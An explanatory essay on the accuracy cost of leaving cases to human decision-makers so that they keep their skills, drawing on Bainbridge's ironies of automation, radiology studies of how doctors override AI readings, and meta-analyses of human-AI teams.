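# The accuracy cost of keeping people deciding cases to maintain their skills

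## What it means to keep a person deciding for the sake of practice

When an AI system decides a kind of case more accurately than the people who used to decide it, the organisation that runs the system may still leave some of those cases to people so that they stay practised. People will get some cases wrong that the AI would have got right, but the practice may help if the AI is ever unavailable or unreliable and people have to do the work. Much of the current argument draws on radiology, though the idea is older than modern AI and comes from research on process plants and cockpits.

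Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, and 5% of the readings are wrong when the AI decides, compared with 7% when a clinician has the final say. If the AI decided every scan, the clinic would make 500 errors a year. If the clinician decided 1,000 of the scans and the AI decided the rest, the clinic would make about 20 more errors, because the clinician would get about 70 of those 1,000 wrong and the AI would have got about 50 wrong. Leaving all 10,000 to the clinician would add about 200 errors. Whether keeping a clinician reading scans is worth 20 extra errors a year depends on how much harm each error does and how likely the clinic is to need the clinician to work without the AI.

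### Terms and the accuracy gap

The clinic's 1,000 scans are retained cases, which are real cases that an organisation leaves to a person's final decision mainly to keep that person in practice. An old scan that a trainee reads as an exercise is not a retained case, because no patient depends on the answer. The remaining 9,000 scans go to AI alone, meaning that the AI's output takes effect and no person can change it.

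An unaided person decides without seeing the AI's output, while an assisted person sees it and makes the final decision. The clinic's 7% could describe either way of working, but they give different kinds of practice, since an assisted clinician can simply agree with the AI. An override is a final decision by a person that differs from the AI's output. Only overrides can make an assisted person's accuracy differ from that of AI alone, because anyone who accepts an output also accepts its errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 scans and the clinician overrides it 50 times, correcting 15 mistakes and replacing 35 right answers with wrong ones. The total is then 50 − 15 + 35 = 70 errors. So on a yes-or-no question, an assisted person is more accurate than AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right.

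The accuracy gap is the error rate when the person decides minus the error rate when AI decides alone on the same cases. Here it is 7% − 5%, or 2 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the person makes fewer errors than AI alone.

A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a finding of disease in a healthy patient, who may then have unnecessary tests. A false negative is a missed disease. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans show a cancer, and the AI misses 20 of them and raises 30 false alarms, while the clinician misses 15 and raises 55. The clinician has made 20 more errors but found five more cancers, and a clinic that counts only errors would not notice the extra cancers found. People can also make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other, without becoming more skilled. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*,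 modelled an organisation whose automated checker has just failed. In their numerical example, the staff catch 21.5% of errors when allowed to raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% when allowed to raise them on 20%.

The AI and the clinician must be compared on the same cases because organisations rarely assign cases at random. Suppose 8,000 of the clinic's scans are easy and 2,000 are hard. The AI errs on 3% of the easy scans and 13% of the hard ones, and the clinician on 4% and 19%, which gives the earlier overall rates of 5% and 7%. To be careful, the clinic gives the clinician 1,000 easy scans and the AI the rest. The clinician will then be wrong on 4% of their cases and the AI on 5.2% of its cases. The clinician appears safer, but the AI would have erred on only 3% of those 1,000 scans. To measure the gap properly, the clinic has to run the AI on the clinician's cases without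 showing the clinician its readings, then score both against the diagnosis that later tests confirm.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after clinics introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The drop suggests skill decay, a decline in unaided performance after relying on an automated system, but Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too.

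### Three reasons to leave a decision to a person

An organisation might keep a person in charge of a decision because the person makes it more accurate, because the organisation owes the affected party a human decision, or because the person needs the practice.

One reason to keep a person deciding is accuracy, because people and machines make different errors. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says that even an AI more reliable than an expert on average will make some errors that people would not, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. If radiologists can spot those errors, the pair will outperform either one alone, a possibility that the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls diagnostic complementarity. This reason can be checked against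 data. If the accuracy gap is positive, the person is not adding accuracy and the reason fails, at least for that task and person.

A duty to the affected person does not depend on the accuracy gap in that way. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Communications of the ACM for *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that some decisions, particularly those affecting other people, must remain with humans, and that people must be able to account for their actions. On this view, a patient or defendant has a claim to a human decision even where a machine would err less often. Honouring the claim leads to more errors when the gap is wide, but the claim still stands, and the person who holds it benefits at once.

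*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper on how AI systems should hand out tasks, suggests that a delegation system should perhaps accept minor inefficiencies now and then by "intentionally delegating some tasks to humans" to maintain their skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model this tradeoff in *Managing the Human Fallback*. A firm chooses how far to involve a worker whose output falls short of the AI's. More involvement lowers output today but leaves the worker more skilled tomorrow. If workers cannot leave for another employer, the firm benefits from those skills only during fallback, when people take over decisions because the AI is unavailable or has become unreliable. The model separates the AI's capability, how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, how often it works. Each case left to the worker sacrifices more accuracy when the AI is more capable, and the firm benefits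 less from maintaining the worker's skills when the AI is more reliable, because fallback is rarer.

An organisation might keep a person deciding cases to improve accuracy, to give patients a human decision, or to keep the person in practice. Practice is the only one of these reasons that involves accepting lower accuracy now for a later benefit. It is also the only one that a simulator could satisfy, if the simulator teaches well enough, because practising on a simulator doesn't make the reading of today's scan more accurate or give today's patient a human decision.

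Some rules rest almost entirely on practice. Gan and Gan cite American regulations under which an airline pilot may not serve without three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days, and a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Most policies mix practice with other reasons. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment, to develop their own judgement. The Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends the same order in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but mainly as a simple protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. A trial finding that reading first did not improve accuracy would undercut Pesapane's main reason but not Wu's. The European Union's AI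 Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and that the overseers have the necessary competence and training, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how they are to keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

Mixing these reasons causes a practical problem, because managers can defend a policy that fails on one ground by switching to another. Suppose the invented clinic lets its clinician decide all 10,000 scans for the sake of accuracy, then measures a gap of 2 percentage points, or 200 extra errors. Its managers might reply that the clinician needs the practice. That may be true, but if 1,000 scans a year are enough, practice justifies only 20 of those errors, and the other 180 need a different defence.

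### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why automation and human skill conflict in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the process industries with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call for help when it is not.

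An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that the automation has kept them from practicing. Bainbridge cited studies in which an experienced operator moved a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one made it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and getting feedback, so classroom instruction is a poor substitute. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

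Monitoring does not solve this problem. Vigilance research had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, a human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also noted that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never have the chance to form. Wu calls the same worry about radiology trainees "never-skilling".

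One of her remedies was, in effect, the retained case, with the operator using hands-on control for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was laughable, she wrote, operators must have simulator practice, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

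Bainbridge did not estimate how much worse a plant would run while operators controlled it by hand, or how quickly their skills would fade without that practice. She relied on general findings about memory and motor skill and on a handful of studies of operators. Part of her argument also applies poorly to medicine. Plant operators need an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which they may spend 15 to 30 minutes building before they take control, whereas a radiologist starts each scan afresh. Her argument about long-term knowledge applies much better, since reading scans depends heavily on experience with earlier ones.

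In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch judged the problems still unresolved and linked an aviation accident to a lack of occasional manual control. The Federal Aviation Administration had taken up her remedy in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to build manual flying into normal operations. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

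### The debate in 2026

Hospitals are arguing about this now because their leaders have begun to say publicly that AI decides better than doctors. In April the head of New York City's public hospital system said that AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancers and could replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). In August the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors went further in the medical journal JAMA, arguing in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that people who stay in the loop to correct a better AI are likely to make its results worse, and that deskilling will widen the gap. Khosla has a financial stake in the outcome, and the article is as much a forecast as a finding. Practising doctors mostly reject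 the conclusion. In a survey described in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI recommendations.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June that, in a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Joseph Cavallo, a physician, told Diagnostic Imaging that residents need an "ironclad skill set" as well as a good grasp of AI (*Balancing 'Ironclad' Clinical Skills with AI Literacy in Radiology Residency Training*, 2026). In late October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Singh and colleagues list some of the measures institutions use, including AI-free settings and a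 minimum number of unaided cases before a clinician gets access to the tool.

People disagree about which skills are worth the effort of maintaining. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised this question at a conference and said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Association of American Medical Colleges for *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* that losing some skills is fine, and that he no longer knows how to read a map. But he said doctors must stay sharp in the work they will have to do when the AI is unavailable, and pointed to the simulator tests that airline pilots take every six months.

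Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. Speaking at the same conference as Poon, he said he had once feared for younger surgeons who trained on laparoscopic and robotic methods and did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to know how, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications. His example shows that a skill can become obsolete before anyone has to fall back on it, but it is less informative about what happened to patients who had complications in the meantime.

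## How radiologists lose accuracy when they have the final say over a better system

The invented clinic made 20 extra errors a year because its clinician was less accurate than the AI on the scans the clinic left to them. In real radiology, the size of the loss depends heavily on what radiologists do when the AI disagrees with them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first reported in 2023, revised August 2026).

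### The chest X-ray experiment

The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition on a list. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, and said whether the patient should have treatment or follow-up.

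Most of the radiologists (159) assessed 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and saw no patient twice. Another 33, who worked for a health system in Vietnam, assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated assessments let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed after seeing the AI's prediction.

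Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read every case with its clinical history, and a condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

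Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of a condition to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking the two patients correctly scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers also calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would score 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists' readings added useful information to the AI's predictions.

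AUC measures how well a reader ranks patients, so a gap in AUC does not convert directly into a gap in accuracy. A reader who ranks patients well can still make many errors by ordering follow-up too often or too rarely.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer per patient. The distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they could see its predictions, but the distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict stayed at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Everyone studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to pass a quiz before starting, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the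 AI was inaccurate.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

### How the radiologists combined their opinion with the AI's

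Extra information should never harm someone who uses it perfectly, because they can always give it the weight it deserves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes that would produce this pattern, using a model of how people update their beliefs that goes back to the economist David Grether.

The model works in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The radiologist starts with their own odds that the patient has the condition, formed without the AI. They then see the AI's prediction, which counts as strong evidence if the AI gives that prediction much more often to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't. The model combines the two like this:

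odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The exponent b is the weight on the AI's evidence, and d is the weight on the radiologist's own reading. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. A weight below 1 means that the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and a weight of 0 means that they ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which means that the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

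Radiologists also misjudged how much new information the AI's prediction gave them. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so if both suspect disease because of the same shadow, the prediction mostly repeats what the radiologist already knows. To use it properly, the radiologist has to consider how surprising it is given what they have seen. In the model that fit the data best, radiologists skipped this step and treated the prediction as if it came from a separate source.

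To test this, the researchers needed a benchmark for what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from each pair of readings, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then compared three versions of the updating model. The version that ignored the overlap between the two readings fit clearly better than the two that allowed for it. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the finding that the AI gave no average gain.

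Suppose a patient has an airspace opacity, but the radiologist puts the probability at only 10%, or odds of 0.11. The AI puts it at 80%, or odds of 4. According to the panel, 14.7% of the readings for the two main findings in the experiment should have been positive, which is odds of 0.17. The AI's prediction raises those odds to 4, so the strength of its evidence is 4 divided by 0.17, or about 23. The radiologist weights the AI's evidence by an exponent of 0.26, which reduces it to about 2.3, and their own odds by an exponent of 0.88, which gives about 0.14. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.33, a probability of 25%.

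Whether a 25% probability is enough to order follow-up depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disease. The median radiologist in the experiment acted as though a false alarm was half as bad, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability is above one third. At 25%, the radiologist overrides the AI, which was right, and sends the patient home with an untreated opacity.

The radiologist should not have used the full factor of 23, because part of the AI's evidence came from features they had already considered. Suppose that, for X-rays this radiologist would rate at 10%, the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by only 8. The correct odds would then be 0.89, a probability of 47%, and the patient should still have had follow-up.

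Ignoring the overlap can also push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a healthy patient has a slightly suspicious X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI both put the probability of disease at 30%. Neither estimate alone would lead to a follow-up. If the AI usually gives 45% to X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, its 30% is mildly reassuring. But the radiologist compares it with the 14.7% that is normal for all patients and takes it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 38% and orders a follow-up that the patient does not need.

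In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap moved radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, where seeing the AI's prediction took them 0.042 further from the panel's verdict. In another 25.1%, where the researchers' model predicted that the AI would help, it brought them 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4%, where the model's prediction was ambiguous, the AI took them 0.032 further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out.

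A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI can't make them less accurate than they would be unaided. They can still be much less accurate than the AI alone, because they keep errors it would have avoided. Using the AI can reduce their accuracy only if they make some other mistake, such as counting the same evidence twice.

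The estimate of how much radiologists underweight the AI is uncertain because some people's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. When the researchers corrected the unaided readings for this, the weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own reading. With those weights, the radiologist in the first example would reach 62% and order the follow-up. The version of the model that ignored the overlap still fit best after the correction, so the evidence that radiologists double-count is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue the AI relative to themselves.

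### Where the radiologists did better than the AI

When the AI was uncertain, giving a probability in the middle of the range, the radiologists agreed with the panel more often than the AI did. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, even though its help improved them. Too few patients had AI probabilities above 80% to compare the two in that range. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either the AI or an unaided radiologist should decide most cases, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

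Radiologists also had information the AI lacked. A white patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. Giving radiologists the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdict, whether or not they also saw the AI's predictions.

That 4% depends on how the researchers scored the answers. The panel had read every case with its clinical history, which favours radiologists who had the history too. When the researchers built the standard from the answers of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer helped. When they corrected the radiologists' probabilities for being consistently too high or too low, the gain shrank to about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Clinical history probably helps radiologists, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps much. An AI that could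 read the history as well might remove that advantage.

### How far the result applies

CheXpert dates from 2019 and used images shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels. With a more accurate AI, each wrong override would reduce accuracy more, because the radiologist would be replacing a better answer. But radiologists might override it less often. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

The use of an expert panel as the standard for accuracy matters more. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether the others had seen the clinical history. When they kept the panel but dropped the cases where its average was close to 50%, the AI beat 61%. So the AI was better than most of these radiologists if senior chest specialists are right, and about average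 if ordinary radiologists are right. I think the specialists are the better guide, but the 78% depends on that choice. The finding that assistance didn't help is more robust. Under other ways of scoring, showing radiologists the AI's predictions made them anywhere from about 3% better to about 9% worse.

The radiologists also knew that they were reading old cases and that their answers would not affect any patient. They might have been more careful in a clinic, though the researchers found no sign of this. On the two main findings, they disagreed with the panel 19.4% of the time, the same rate as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays. The experiment did not test whether training, or months of working with the AI, would teach radiologists when to trust it.

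### Prostate scans

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested whether showing radiologists their own results would help. Their study was much smaller, with eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy looking for significant prostate cancers on MRI scans. It had a better standard of truth, because biopsies had shown whether each patient in the test had cancer.

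In the first round, the radiologists read 75 scans. For each one, they made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their diagnosis. At least 30 days later they did a second round. Before it started, each radiologist saw their own first-round accuracy with and without the AI, and the accuracy of the AI alone. They then read 100 scans, including 50 from the first round, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

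| Scans | Unaided radiologists | Assisted radiologists | AI alone | Accuracy gap, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 3.1 points |
| Second round, 100 scans | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% | 6.4 points |
| 50 shared scans, first round | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 4.3 points |
| 50 shared scans, second round | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% | 5.3 points |

The AI made the radiologists more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. The gap between assisted radiologists and the AI alone was statistically significant in the second round and on the 50 shared scans in both rounds, but not on the full 75 scans of the first round. If these gaps held in practice, radiologists deciding 1,000 cases would make about 60 to 75 more errors than the AI alone if they worked unaided, and about 30 to 65 more if the AI assisted them.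 The numbers may not carry over to a clinic, since about a third of the patients in the test had cancer and a clinic's share may be different.

In the first round, the eight radiologists made 600 final diagnoses and overrode the AI in 147 of them. They were right in 64 of those overrides and wrong in 83, which added 19 errors and lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the second round, they overrode the AI in 173 of 800 diagnoses. They were right in 61 and wrong in 112, which added 51 errors and lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

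Chen and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious because they don't want to miss a cancer. This explains some of the wrong overrides. In the second round, the radiologists added 86 false alarms and removed 46 of the AI's. But they dismissed 26 cancers that the AI had found and caught only 15 that it had missed. Caution would have led to more false alarms and fewer missed cancers, but these overrides increased both.

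The radiologists rarely changed their minds once they had made a diagnosis. In the first round, each initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and switched to its answer in about a fifth of those cases. They were right 78% of the time when they switched and 44% of the time when they kept their own answer. After seeing these results, they were no more accurate on the 50 shared scans in the second round than in the first. Their average rating of the AI's accuracy fell from 2.4 out of 5 after the first round to 2.1 after the second, although they had by then seen its scores next to their own.

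The study had a small sample of eight radiologists, and its second round included only 32 patients with cancer. That round changed both the feedback and the timing of the AI's answer, so the study can't separate their effects. But like the chest X-ray experiment, it found that AI assistance leaves much of the AI's advantage unused, and it measured accuracy against a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion.

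Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists. In the first round, the vote was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 69.3% for AI alone. In the second round, it was right on 75%, just below the AI's 76%. The radiologists had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, and combining their votes brought some of it out. Few hospitals could afford to have eight radiologists read every scan.

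### Differences between radiologists

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists were more accurate with the AI's predictions than without them. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, says in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that researchers shouldn't consider only the average effect, because AI helps some radiologists and hurts others. An earlier analysis of the same data, by Yu and colleagues in 2024, found that a radiologist's accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it, even though less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct.

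Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated. Among equally well calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated ones did. This makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to accept advice.

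The differences were small. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation above average gained about 0.7 percentage points less from the AI, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation above average gained about 0.5 points more. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, and neither result was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. An organisation could not use these numbers to confidently predict which of its radiologists the AI would help.

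Martin also found that radiologists made errors on 9.91% of their assessments without the AI and 9.39% with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement, but they measured how close the radiologists' probabilities were to the panel's verdict on two common findings, while Martin counted right and wrong answers on 15 findings, most of them rare. Error rates are a poor measure of performance on rare findings. For the 13 findings left after excluding the two most common types, only 4.3% of the panel's verdicts were positive, so a radiologist who marked everything as absent would be wrong 4.3% of the time. The radiologists in the study were wrong about twice as often, even though they found some of the disease.

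Radiologists also differ in how often they reject an AI's findings in ordinary hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all of them. The average rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

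The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists were learning to trust a good system and avoiding errors, or that they were giving up good judgement, depending on who was usually right when they disagreed with the AI. Follow-up scans provide some evidence about a different kind of disagreement, in which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not seen. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologists and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, though some clots may have cleared in the meantime. Patient deaths did not change after the AI arrived, which is reassuring about the system as a whole but doesn't show whether the radiologists or the AI made fewer mistakes.

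### Which studies measure the accuracy gap

The chest X-ray and prostate studies can measure the accuracy gap because the researchers also scored the AI alone on the radiologists' cases. Martin's half-point gain compares assisted radiologists with unaided ones, so it shows that the AI helped a little on that measure, but not whether assisted radiologists did better or worse than the AI alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham's agreement rates don't measure the gap either.

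A study can find that AI assistance made doctors better even though they still did worse than the AI alone, so the loss is easy to miss. The prostate study found both. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which assisted doctors did worse than the AI alone. Kim and colleagues (2020) studied breast cancer on mammograms, and Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) studied tuberculosis on chest X-rays of patients with HIV. Chen and colleagues knew of only one medical study in which assisted doctors beat both the AI and unaided doctors. In that study, by Steiner and colleagues (2018), pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They raised no false alarms without help, which suggests that the task was fairly easy for them.

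Breast screening could provide better evidence, because screening programmes read huge numbers of scans and can follow the women for years. But trials of AI in screening usually compare radiologists reading with and without AI support. Finding more cancers in the AI group would show that the support is useful. It would not show whether the AI alone would have found even more, because radiologists make the final decision in both groups.

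Recording the AI's own answer for every scan would help, but it would not be enough to show how many of the radiologists' overrides were right. If the AI flags a mammogram and the radiologist decides that it is normal, the woman goes home without a biopsy. If she has cancer, the trial will count it only if it shows up later. If the flag was a false alarm, she will probably never have a biopsy that proves it. Agarwal and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and it is one reason they used an expert panel. A trial could reduce the problem by offering further tests to the women whom the AI flagged and the radiologist cleared, or to a random sample of them, though this would mean more tests for healthy women.

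## How large the loss has been in other kinds of decision

Most of the evidence on people who have the final say over a better system comes from outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. The tasks included diagnosing patients, forecasting demand and spotting deepfakes, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

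### The size of the average loss

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one group averaged 2.3 points below the other.

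Across 370 comparisons, the combination of person and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores, where the 50th would mean no difference. The combination did better than people alone (g = +0.64). A hospital cannot work out from these figures how many extra errors to expect, because the same g is a large difference where scores vary widely and a tiny one where everybody scores about the same.

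An organisation that keeps people deciding for practice has an AI that is better than they are, so the most relevant results are those where the AI alone was stronger than the people. In those cases, the combination of people and AI fell short of the AI by 0.54. The overall average is a less useful guide because it also includes cases where the people were stronger, and there the combination beat both by 0.46.

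Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the researchers used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time, and changed only the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, unaided people would therefore make 180 more errors per 1,000 hotel reviews and assisted people 40 more, but assisted people would make 170 fewer errors per 1,000 bird pictures.

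Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain why the results were so good in the bird task, though the experiments did not test it. In the hotel-review task, people must have been wrong in more than half of their overrides, since a review is either fake or genuine.

The result also varied with the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though with only 34 comparisons the gain could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with people supplying the idea and the AI filling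 in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided a task into parts in advance.

Some of the measured loss may come from the choice of baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination of people and AI with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever had the higher average in the same experiment. When those two averages are close, the higher one is often higher partly by luck, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is. This bias is smallest where the AI was far ahead.

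### Newer experiments

Most of the AI systems in those experiments made classifications or predictions rather than generating text or images. The loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in research on generative AI. Their second analysis covered 420 papers, with little overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20 and still statistically significant.

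That second estimate rests on only the 54 of the 451 experiments that tested the AI alone. The others, like the breast screening trials, can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. They describe their own checks as a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

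People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that a typical participant did about 30 trials in one sitting, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answers. The effect size for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

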